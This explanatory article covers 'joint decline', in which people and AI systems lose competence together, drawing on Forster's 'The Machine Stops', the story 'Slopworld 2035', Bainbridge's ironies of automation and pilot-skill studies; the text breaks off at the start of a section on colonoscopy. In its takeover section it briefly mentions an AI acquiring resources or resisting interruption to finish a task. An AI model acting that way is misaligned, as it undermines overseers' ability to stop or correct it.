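# When people and AI systems decline together: the scenario of mutual dependence

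## What joint decline means

Joint decline is a scenario in which people and the AI systems they depend on both lose competence, and neither can make up for the other's loss. People come to rely on the systems for work they no longer know how to do. The systems still need people for upkeep, correction and new knowledge, which people become worse at providing. A power grid or a hospital stops working without anyone taking over, because neither people nor AI systems can keep it running.

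The scenario has three conditions:

- people depend on the machines to get things done;
- the machines depend on people for maintenance, correction and new knowledge;
- both lose competence.

Joint decline requires people and AI systems to depend on each other. A failing machine rarely does more than waste time and money if people can still do the work themselves. Human decline doesn't harm machines that can build, repair and teach themselves, so anything that goes wrong for people in that case happens in some other way. Mutual dependence is not worrying in itself. A hospital depends on its scanners, which depend on technicians, and this arrangement can last for decades.

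The scenario has no settled name, and "joint decline" is a plain description of it. The closest formal statement is in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, where Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) put human cognition, data quality and the capability of language models into a single feedback loop. They call the loop's bad outcome "degenerative convergence". They also observe that researchers usually study the human and machine halves separately, and the existing terms reflect this split. For the human half, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists "deskilling", "intuition rust", "cognitive dependence", "cognitive debt" and "cognitive surrender", and *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "capability erosion". In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) describe "dependency collapse", in which people lose their abilities while the AI stays as good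 as ever. For the machine half, the term is "model collapse", the loss of variety and accuracy in models that developers train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

"Competence" also needs a definition, because people and AI systems can both lose it while their everyday performance stays good. For people, it means fallback skill, the ability to do a task when the machine fails. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), a mathematical study of how tools affect skill, describes a pattern in which people rely on a tool more and more, and their results with it stay high while their ability without it collapses. The fading of unused skills is the well-measured part of that account, which draws on a meta-analysis of 189 data points from 53 studies.

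A decline in AI systems can be hidden in a similar way. Wu and colleagues predict that models trained repeatedly on machine-made text will get worse at unfamiliar problems while holding steady, or even improving, on familiar ones. Ordinary tests consist largely of familiar problems, so they could miss the decline. The prediction comes from a framework that Wu and colleagues call conceptual and have not checked against data. A system can also get worse at its job without changing at all, if conditions change and nobody updates it.

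### Four combinations of people and machines

People can stay competent or decline, and so can machines, which gives four combinations. Satellite navigation supplies an everyday example of each.

| | Machines improving | Machines declining |
|---|---|---|
| **People competent** | **Healthy use.** A taxi driver who knows the city uses satnav to avoid traffic jams, and the traffic data get better every year. | **Failing tools that skilled people can replace.** The maps go out of date. The driver notices a wrong turn, switches the device off and drives from memory. |
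| **People declining** | **Enfeeblement with good machines.** After years of following the screen, the driver cannot cross the city without it, but the screen is nearly always right. | **Joint decline.** The maps go out of date, no driver knows the roads well enough to report the errors, and so nobody corrects them. |

There is some evidence that relying on satnav weakens drivers' ability to find their way without it. Park and colleagues cite a three-year study of satnav users in which heavier use was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory (a correlation of −0.68), though the correlation alone doesn't show that satnav caused the decline. They also cite research showing that London taxi drivers, who navigate without satnav, have a larger posterior hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, than bus drivers who follow fixed routes.

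In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as increasingly capable AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This scenario belongs with the good machines at the bottom left, but it fits only loosely, because people could in principle keep their skills and still lose influence.

A society can slide from healthy use into enfeeblement without anyone noticing, because the machine keeps working. If the machine no longer needs people, the society can stay enfeebled but well served for as long as the machine lasts. If the machine still depends on people, their decline begins to deprive it of something essential, and the society drifts towards joint decline.

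So far, AI systems have improved quickly. Park and colleagues divided the scores of AI models by those of human experts on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average ratio was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and later systems have scored higher. Benchmarks are a narrow measure, but anyone who argues for joint decline has to explain how this trend would reverse, which takes more explaining than the decline in people.

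### Enfeeblement

Enfeeblement is the loss of abilities and initiative through reliance on machines, whether or not the machines get worse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the term. According to Rousse (2026) in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Russell warned that people who hand over more and more work will lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

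Later writers differ on what the decline includes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) covers physical as well as mental weakening, and harm from AI interference as well as from AI assistance. It proposes that societies keep measuring abilities such as attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory, so that they can detect a widespread decline early. Rousse thinks that accounts based on lost knowledge leave out the worst loss, which is the capacity to care: to notice what matters, put it into words, commit to it under uncertainty and organise with others around it. On this view, these abilities need practice like other skills, and a system that drafts every message and picks the best option removes the opportunities to practise them.

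A whole society reaches this point mostly through small steps that each seem sensible, according to Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Delegating a task saves effort but makes the next one a little harder to do unaided, so people delegate that one too. In time they may lose the judgement to tell when the machine's advice is wrong. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that companies are under pressure to replace workers with AI because it is faster and cheaper, which leaves people with little reason to learn the skills in the first place.

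People can decline even when the AI they depend on is good. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as people across the board, that acts in humanity's best interests. Because its decisions are better than human ones, it becomes irrational for people to make their own, and they lose the ability. Krook compares the result to conservatorship, the legal arrangement under which a guardian decides for someone who cannot. People in this scenario may be badly diminished, but a competent AI still looks after them, whereas in joint decline the AI is failing as well.

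### What machines need from people

That difference rests on the machines' need for people, which takes three forms.

AI systems depend on people most tangibly for physical upkeep. They run on chips that factories must make and replace, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. Formal work tends to leave this out. The loop that Wu and colleagues describe includes education, data curation and technical innovation, but not physical maintenance. Yet physical failure is the hardest kind to overlook, since a data centre without power stops at once.

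When people and AI systems decline together, errors are much easier to miss. To correct a machine, someone has to notice that an answer is wrong, know or find out the right one, and be in a position to change it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty as an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the more its human operator's skill and attention fade, leaving the operator least prepared when intervention matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Newcomers may never acquire the knowledge needed to step in. Experts also rely on the machine too much, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. A second AI system can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but two systems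 that learned from the same material may well miss the same errors.

AI systems also depend on new knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of an economic model of knowledge erosion, illustrates this with a physician who works through a difficult diagnosis. The work gives the patient an answer and, as a by-product, adds a little to medical knowledge. If an AI system supplies the diagnosis, the patient still gets an answer, but medical knowledge gains nothing. If the system's advice is good, physicians have less reason to work through such cases themselves. The shared stock of knowledge then shrinks, and the system's advice gets worse because it draws on that stock.

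In the model, the loop ends in collapse only if people cut their effort sharply once the machine meets their immediate needs. A physician who stays curious, or whose hospital requires independent diagnoses, breaks the loop. Russell, in an interview published as *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, is less sure that curiosity will last without support. He regards scientific curiosity as a product of thousands of years of culture rather than something natural, which would mean that a culture could also stop producing it. The argument also assumes that AI adds nothing to the common stock of knowledge, a premise that becomes harder to defend as AI systems begin to produce research results of their own.

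All three needs could shrink as robots and AI systems improve, probably at different rates. A system that could make discoveries but not keep its own power supply running would still depend on people, though more on electricians than on scientists. Joint decline is possible only while at least one of these needs remains and people are losing the ability to meet it.

### Takeover and existential catastrophe

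In the best-known scenario of AI disaster, takeover, capable AI systems seize control from people, suddenly or by plan. The usual argument starts with why humans are in charge now. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity controls its own destiny because of its mental abilities, while chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans, and that an AI able to outperform people at almost every task would put this control in doubt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that an AI need not hate anyone to be dangerous, since it may acquire resources or resist interruption simply because doing so helps it finish its task. *Slopworld 2035*, a short story with commentary, points out that such scenarios tend to assume AI becomes much smarter and more powerful than the best humans. Joint decline doesn't require AI that capable, only AI that is good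 enough, or looks good enough, for people to stop practising their own skills.

Takeover counts as a possible existential catastrophe, and whether joint decline does depends on what the phrase means. The most widely used definition is Ord's, which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes three endings:

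- extinction, a world without humans;
- unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation;
- unrecoverable dystopia, a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value.

He described the collapse to Fitch as one that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. His example of dystopia was a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

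In all three, humanity cannot recover. Suffering alone, however great, does not meet the definition. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, but Grey and Segerie class it as catastrophic rather than existential because Europe recovered. Some accounts do not require suffering at all. Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of human influence as existential even if people go on living in material comfort. Ord emphasizes permanence because he is concerned with humanity's potential. Survivors may be able to rebuild after a terrible disaster, but a permanent one prevents everything that could have come afterwards. It also removes the usual remedy for mistakes, which is to learn from them and do better next time.

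*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that the term "existential catastrophe" covers slow-moving catastrophes as well as those with a clear beginning and end, so a gradual loss of skill could qualify. Not everyone uses Ord's definition, though. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys four broad approaches, one of which defines the term by human extinction. Joint decline that left survivors would not count under that definition.

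Under Ord's definition, joint decline comes closest to unrecoverable collapse, but the hard part is establishing that the collapse would be unrecoverable. The machines could fail and many of the people who depended on them could die, but the catastrophe would still be recoverable if the survivors or their grandchildren relearned enough to rebuild. For recovery, Sienicki and Sienicki require only enough capacity for a viable human future, even if its institutions and technologies differ from the old ones.

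Two questions therefore apply to every case, whether it comes from fiction, aviation, AI training or a mathematical model. Do both the people and the machine decline, or does one stay good enough to make up for the other? Once people have lost the ability to do without the machine, could they regain it?

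## Two stories of joint decline: "The Machine Stops" and "Slopworld 2035"

The fullest accounts of joint decline are works of fiction. In *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster imagined a world in which one vast machine keeps everyone alive until it breaks down. The blogger titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who doubts most arguments that AI will destroy humanity, posted *Slopworld 2035* on 14 April 2025. In that story, chatbots replace experts despite being worse than them.

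A story is not evidence that anything will happen. titotal warns that fiction encourages readers to suspend disbelief and leaves no room for probabilities, because it has to state that one thing happened. But an author has to decide what leads to what, so readers can check whether each step would work outside the story.

### Life inside the Machine

Forster's characters live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room. They press buttons for food, clothing, music, a hot bath or a bed. They talk to each other through glowing plates and spend their days giving and listening to short lectures and exchanging "ideas". Vashti, the main character, lectures on music. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth and hates living this way.

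These people have lost a great deal before anything goes wrong with the Machine. The authorities kill infants who show signs of growing up strong, on the grounds that a strong person would be unhappy living in a room. The Book of the Machine is a manual that lists the right button for every need. When a man boarding an air-ship drops his copy, he leaves it on the ground because he is used to the floor lifting things back to him at home. After a blind in Vashti's cabin flies open and lets in the sunlight, the attendant offers her another cabin because mending blinds is not an attendant's job.

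Their standards have slipped too. The plates show faces but not the nuances of expression, and Vashti considers the picture adequate. The narrator remarks that humanity had long since accepted something "good enough".

At this point in the story, people have grown weak, but the Machine still works superbly and serves them well. Kuno finds an old ventilation shaft and climbs to the surface without a permit. The Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, closes the hole he made in the tunnel and sends out long white worms to drag him back.

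The Machine still needs people, though. Kuno tells his mother that people exist only as blood corpuscles in its arteries, and that it would let them die if it could work without them. They still have work to do on it, even if few think about what the work is for.

### How the Machine stops

The collapse takes up the third and last part of the story. It begins when the authorities abolish respirators, the breathing masks that people need to visit the surface. Visits had already become unfashionable, and the only complaints come from a few lecturers who can no longer get to the things they lecture about.

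Everyone in the rooms except Kuno believes that the surface supports no life beyond some ferns and a little grass. He knows this is wrong because a woman came to help him there before one of the worms killed her. Once the respirators are gone, nobody can go up and look, so the others can't correct their false belief about the only way out. When the air fails at the end of the story, people in the tunnels scream for respirators.

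The lecturers soon adapt. A lecturer on the sea had once put on a respirator and gone to see it. Lecturers on the subject now compile their material from earlier lectures, and audiences find the result just as stimulating. One celebrated speaker warns, "Beware of first-hand ideas!" He recommends studying the French Revolution through a chain of ten thinkers, each passing on what the one before thought, and he looks forward to a generation that has got beyond facts. The chain resembles the training of AI models on the output of earlier models, though Forster's copyists are all human.

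People also begin to worship the Machine. They pray to the lifts, the plates or the Book, and anyone who refuses a minimum of worship risks Homelessness, which is expulsion to the surface and is assumed to mean death. This worship makes faults hard to report. When Kuno tells Vashti that the Machine is stopping, she laughs and tells a friend that the idea would be impious if it were not mad.

By now nobody understands the Machine as a whole. The people who did have died, leaving full directions, and each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them. The better a worker knows his own duties, the less he knows about his neighbour's, so people serve the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". This division of work causes no trouble until a fault crosses from one person's portion into another's and no one can trace it. Forster doesn't blame a villain for the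 decline. Even the Central Committee, the nearest thing to a government, only announces changes it did not cause.

The first faults are small. Gasping sighs spoil Vashti's music, and her friend hears a jarring noise. The artificial fruit turns mouldy, the bath water stinks, and the poetry machine produces defective rhymes. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the music shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it does not accept personal complaints. When she asks whether anybody else has complained, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus refuses to answer. So each person knows about a few faults but cannot find out that they are everywhere.

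Then people stop minding the faults. Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody. Forster puts this down to subservience, but people who aren't unusually meek could do the same. Someone comparing today's music with yesterday's will notice very little, and comparing it with the music of ten years ago requires a good memory or an old recording. People who get used to a fault also stop reporting it. Vashti can't repair anything, but her complaints at least tell the repairers that something is wrong, until she begins to enjoy the sighs and stops complaining.

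One day the beds fail to appear, all over the world, and people cannot get used to going without sleep. Forster's narrator dates the collapse of humanity from this moment. People first suspect sabotage and want the culprit punished. The committee calms them by confessing that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. This fault matters most, because the Apparatus repairs everything else and nobody knows how to repair it. The lecturer on the French Revolution asks his audience to be patient with the Apparatus because it has treated them so well in the past, and they applaud.

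The light dims and the air turns foul. People talk wildly of emergency measures, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. This darkly comic request is the story's only attempt to win back a lost skill, and it comes after Vashti has trouble seeing across her own room. Then the communication system breaks down without warning. The hum of the Machine stops, and the silence itself kills thousands of people who have never known it. Vashti finds Kuno among the dying in the tunnel outside her room, and they die together when an air-ship crashes through the city.

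Some people are still alive on the surface. Kuno says he has met and spoken to the Homeless, and that they are hiding in the mist and ferns until the civilisation below them stops. Vashti fears that some fool will start the Machine again, but Kuno answers that humanity has learnt its lesson.

Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops*, a review of the story, notes that Forster does not go into why the Machine eventually fails. That is fair as to the first fault, which has no stated cause, but the gap matters less than it seems because every machine wears out, and the story explains why no one repairs this one. The story's more important limit is that the Machine depends on people only for upkeep. It doesn't learn from them, so when the lecturers retreat from first-hand knowledge, people become more ignorant but the Machine gets no worse.

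### How the chatbots take over from the architects

In *Slopworld 2035* the machines do learn from people, and they are never very good. The title refers to "slop", Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025. The Roots of Progress quotes the dictionary's definition, which covers low-quality digital content that people produce with AI, usually in large amounts.

The story begins when a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm and fires 99% of its architects. Customers now tell a chatbot what building they want, and it shows them a nearly photorealistic model and changes it on request. A developer named Thom Bradley designs a block of flats this way and is delighted with it. But the finished building is dreadful. The basement is in the wrong place for the local pipes, and there is no boiler room. The windows let in too much heat in summer, and black mould grows on the walls because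 the ventilation suits a drier climate.

The chatbot had done much less than Thom thought. It only turned his requests into specifications, which an ordinary program used to assemble a building from ready-made rooms. Underpaid workers in India secretly took over whenever a customer became frustrated, and one overworked architect swapped the materials for cheaper ones. None of them checked whether the building suited its site or told Thom that an idea was bad, which had been a large part of the architects' job.

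Thom makes a bigger profit than he would have with architects, even after paying for some of the repairs. Vastum loses money on every building, but its investors cover the losses because they expect the AI to improve. The harm falls on the residents, who did not choose the design and can't move out because of a housing shortage.

Other industries copy Vastum. AI companies need to show that their products can replace workers, so they replace workers even though the products can't yet do the work. Architects who object seem to be protecting their own jobs. The public can't tell the two kinds of design apart, and on average prefers Vastum's. Companies hire graduates who did their coursework with chatbots. Politicians cut spending on schools and universities because an AI tutor costs less than a teacher. AI eventually reaches the human level, mostly because people's abilities have declined.

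With fewer experts left, there are fewer people to correct the mistakes, and the models start to get worse because they have fewer experts to learn from. Airlines lose planes after 90% of air traffic controllers are let go. Blackouts begin after the people who understood the electricity market are dismissed, and household goods run short once the logistics experts have gone. Vastum keeps its government contracts by blaming Chinese saboteurs.

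In the end, a Vastum enthusiast takes charge of reforming the US military and, on a chatbot's advice, adds AI to the system that warns of nuclear attack. An AI code checker finds no errors, and the system passes its safety tests, including more than a million simulated hours. A few months after it goes live, it mistakes a large group of escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age.

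Joint decline happens in the middle of this plot, though titotal gives the models' decline only a sentence. Joint decline doesn't destroy civilisation, however. A badly tested warning system could mistake balloons for missiles even in a country with excellent architects. The loss of expertise makes the mistake more likely, because it removes the people who would have objected, but the damage is so great because the system is connected to nuclear weapons.

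In a commentary on the story, titotal lists real precedents for some of its steps. Amazon presented its "Just Walk Out" grocery shops as fully automated, but remote workers in India reviewed 70% of the transactions. A freelance translator whom titotal knows receives machine translations to "proofread" at a lower rate than she would earn for translating, though correcting them takes nearly as long as starting from scratch. Another precedent ended differently from the story. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States announced that a chatbot would replace its staff, but the chatbot advised people to lose weight. The association soon withdrew it because the harm was easy to see and the association could not blame anyone else.

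### Why mediocre AI might be enough

According to titotal, a catastrophe of this kind is very unlikely. It would require better AI than existed in 2025 and a public that liked AI much more. Many people already disliked AI companies, so titotal expects a backlash would bring regulation that made much of this automation illegal long before society got that far. The story therefore includes a turn towards oligarchy, in which a few technology companies control the media and have the support of both main political parties. titotal thinks such a turn is under way in the United States but is not strong enough to make the story come true.

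Even so, titotal considers the story more likely than the usual scenarios of AI takeover, for three reasons. The AI only has to fool the people who buy it, not outwit humanity or invent new weapons. The scenario also depends little on alignment, meaning whether an AI's goals match human ones. A system that wants the best for everyone can still kill people by doing its job badly, and people may be less careful with it because it is friendly. Finally, better AI doesn't automatically solve the problem. If people's confidence in AI rises faster than its abilities, they will keep giving it work it can't handle.

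The argument is strongest where the buyer of a service doesn't have to live with the results, as with Thom and his flats. It is also stronger where quality is hard to judge at the time of purchase, as it is for many services, including much of medicine, law and education. A cheap imitation can then replace the real service before anyone has measured the difference.

But titotal has to take away several ordinary protections to make the plot work. Vastum sells below cost, which would be difficult if investors wanted their money back. The government has waived every building rule except the requirement that buildings not collapse. Tenants have nowhere else to go, and the companies suppress criticism on social media. Any one of these protections would have made things harder for Vastum. A rival that kept its architects could advertise flats without mould, and residents could sue. The argument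 shows that AI can do harm without being brilliant, but not that a whole society would put up with the harm for years, in every industry at once.

Forster's society puts up with it more believably, because it has only one provider. Vashti can't order her music from a different Machine.

### The premises of 2025, a year and a half later

*Slopworld 2035* also depends on AI staying mediocre, and its commentary cites the limits of AI in April 2025. Language models had done badly on the US mathematics olympiad, where the model that had done best in an easier contest came last. titotal took this as a sign that the models were learning to pass tests without learning mathematics. Forecasting bots had also not beaten the best human forecasters in well-organised competitions.

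AI systems got better at mathematics within the year. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, adds that only seven of the 666 human contestants got one. The companies' scores are their own claims, although Xiaohongshu says the olympiad's organisers graded its answers. An investor, Deedy Das, reported full marks for four more models, but AI agents, rather than the organisers, graded those, according to *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report from Jurnalul.

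Forecasting took a little longer. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and might stay ahead until mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). One man in Texas built the winning AI with less than 150 hours of work and a couple of thousand dollars.

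The cup is an imperfect test because, as Hindustan Times notes, its entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and its questions cover only about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in the newsletter Telling the Future, is by a forecaster who had doubted AI a year earlier and now thinks it is close to human performance. He still compares the tournament wins to exhibition results, and he works with one of the companies that make the bots. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems were about level with top human forecasters on a separate set of questions.

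These results count against the premise that AI would stay mediocre while companies pretended otherwise. They also weaken one of titotal's explanations for high test scores, that models had seen the answers during training, because nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when the model makes its prediction.

Another of titotal's explanations has held up better. Exams test only a small part of a profession, and the rest is hard to describe or grade. The architecture bot fails because it has no information about the pipes under the site and never contradicts a client, and a model that won every mathematics olympiad could still make the same mistakes.

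The premise about price looks stronger than it did in 2025. A forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas Hindustan Times reports that one start-up, FutureSearch, delivers its forecasts in ten minutes for a few dollars. FutureSearch's in-house forecaster knows that "he's not secure in his job", a co-founder says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Vastum's architects lost their jobs to a much worse product. If the cheap product is as good as the expensive one, customers gain, and the danger shifts from bad service to enfeeblement, because in time few people may be able to tell when the forecasts have gone wrong. This is less of a problem for forecasting than for most kinds of work, because events show whether a forecast was good even if no human forecaster can check it.

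The idea that trust can grow faster than competence holds up best. It requires only that people rely on AI beyond the point where anyone has tested it, even if the AI isn't bad at anything in particular. Forecasting is again an example. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one thing is if another happens first, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. Governments and companies could use such forecasts to compare policies before choosing one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Researchers still thought it was worse than top human forecasters, and a better test was months away, but the main companies were already offering conditional forecasts as a feature.

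This example is modest because many of the early customers are hedge funds, which can check forecasts against their own profits and stop paying if the forecasts don't help. A government that used the same forecasts to choose a policy would find it harder to learn from a mistake, since it would never see what the other policy would have done. One of the start-ups, Mantic, has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times.

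There is also some evidence that people put up with poor work from machines. Merriam-Webster's editors, quoted by The Roots of Progress, wrote of the reaction to slop in 2025 that "people found it annoying, and people ate it up". Vashti likewise complains but carries on listening. However, people's reaction to funny cat videos is a poor guide to how they would react to mould or blackouts, and Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* is more hopeful. It argues that new media have always produced floods of rubbish, that audiences adapt, and that some future art grows out of the excess. But audiences can adapt either by learning to skip the rubbish or, like Vashti, by giving up their standards.

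The last premise, that models decline for lack of experts to learn from, finds no support in either contest.

### Who could have repaired the system

In both stories, the service gets worse in small steps, and the people who point this out have no influence. When the failures become too large to ignore, the public is told that saboteurs caused them. The stories differ in how long repair remains possible and what finally prevents it.

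| | Forster's Machine | *Slopworld 2035* |
|---|---|---|
| **What people give up** | Visits to the surface, then any understanding of the whole Machine | Expert jobs, then much of education |
| **Why they accept worse service** | They worship the Machine and get used to its faults | It is cheap, and the companies discredit the experts |
| **Who could have repaired the system** | The people who understood all of it; after them, perhaps, workers who pooled what they knew | The dismissed experts and the few still at work |
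| **When the chance was lost** | Mostly before the first fault, when the last people who understood the whole died | When the war began |
| **What ends it** | The Mending Apparatus fails, followed by communications and power | A false alarm starts a nuclear war |
| **Who survives** | The Homeless, on the surface | Some people, with Stone Age technology |

In Forster's story, the best chance to repair the Machine had passed before anyone heard a sigh in the music. The workers could still have combined their knowledge after that, since each knew a portion of the directions and the plates and wires kept working for some time. But the committee habitually hid complaints, which gave them no reason to. By the time the beds failed, they were looking for someone to blame instead.

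Vastum's architects, by contrast, still know their trade after losing their jobs. The AI boom begins in the late 2020s and the title places the story in 2035, so most of them would still be of working age. A government that wanted to end the blackouts could have rehired the electricity experts it had let go. This would have become harder each year because the schools were no longer training replacements, but the society was still decades away from becoming as ignorant as Forster's. The war makes the loss irreversible. Without it, the miserable decade in *Slopworld 2035* would quite possibly have been followed by a recovery.

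Both stories have survivors, which affects whether such a collapse would count as an existential catastrophe. The survivors in "Slopworld 2035" have to learn to think for themselves again after a war has destroyed most of what could have helped them. The Homeless in "The Machine Stops" are better prepared, because they have been living without the Machine since it threw them out and can breathe the outside air.

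## Pilots and endoscopists: skills that fade while the machine works

Forster and titotal imagined people who forget how to do without a machine. Researchers have looked for a similar loss of skill in airline pilots and in endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera on a flexible tube. Both groups use machines that do part of their job well, but sometimes have to work without them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

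*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automation might weaken people's skills before most of the evidence existed. It deals mainly with industrial plants, where a control system runs a process and a human operator watches it. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and has to take over when something goes wrong, but no longer does the routine work that used to prepare people for these hard cases.

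Taking over from the machine requires practised manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge notes that after years of watching a screen, an expert may have become a beginner again. He will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or his own clumsy correction.

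Taking over from the machine requires knowledge too, and people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching the machine is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company probably installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator is in a poor position to check those decisions.

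It follows that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the previous year. In a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, which is a climb away from an abandoned landing. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use and gave them a copilot who carried out orders but never pointed out a mistake.

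The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot where to steer) off. Yet when they flew the arrival this way, they strayed from the assigned course on one of 48 occasions. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven of 48, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

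During the missed approach, pilots missed more speed targets with partial automation than with none. They missed 12 of 32 when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle, and two of 32 when they used neither.

The mental side of flying had held up much less well. A flight management computer normally follows the whole route, so Casner and colleagues took it away and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons and charts. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it. They remembered how to use the equipment, and 15 of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly. Their difficulty was in keeping track of where they were and what came next:

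- four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart;
- three went below the minimum altitude for the approach;
- seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing;
- six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning it.

Only one pilot got through the exercise without any of the errors that the researchers recorded.

The pilots also faced three instrument faults, after the researchers secretly switched off the system that announces them. They nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many then failed to act on it. All 16 remarked on a faulty altimeter, and 12 followed it anyway until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, every airspeed display was wrong. Fifteen pilots trusted the false reading until they set off the stall warning, which sounds when the wings are close to losing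 lift. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

An older experiment found a similar split between manual and cognitive skills. Casner and colleagues describe how Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had retained their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and awareness of the aircraft's position had deteriorated.

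When Casner and colleagues wrote, US rules on recent experience reflected this difference. Pilots could go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they wanted to fly on instruments. However, these limits address time away from flying, so an airline pilot can easily meet them while a computer does the navigating.

Casner and colleagues think attention explains which pilots kept their mental skills. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Perhaps following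 what the computer is doing keeps pilots in practice, or some people may be more easily distracted and make more mistakes whatever equipment they use. The study has no earlier test of the 16 pilots, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost.

### Air France 447

A real crew faced false airspeeds on 1 June 2009, in an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds briefly disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had already left the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), and two copilots were at the controls.

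The pilots' control inputs destabilised the aircraft. BEA found that they never connected the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it, and that they noticed late that they had left their flight path. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Aviation Safety Network records that all 228 people on board died.

The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The automation handed over control without warning, in a rare situation, to people who had to work out what was wrong while flying the aircraft. But the accident doesn't prove that the copilots had lost a skill. Flying's *The Final Chapter* attributes almost all the events in the official account to crew training and expectations, and a crew can fail at something because they never learned it properly.

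Airline travel became much safer over the decades when automation spread. Better engines, training and air traffic control contributed, so the trend doesn't measure the effect of automation alone. But it rules out the simple story that pilots forget how to fly and more aircraft crash, and one crash isn't enough to show that automation has made flying more dangerous.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

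In medicine, researchers have compared the same doctors before and after they started using AI. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well they do this is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

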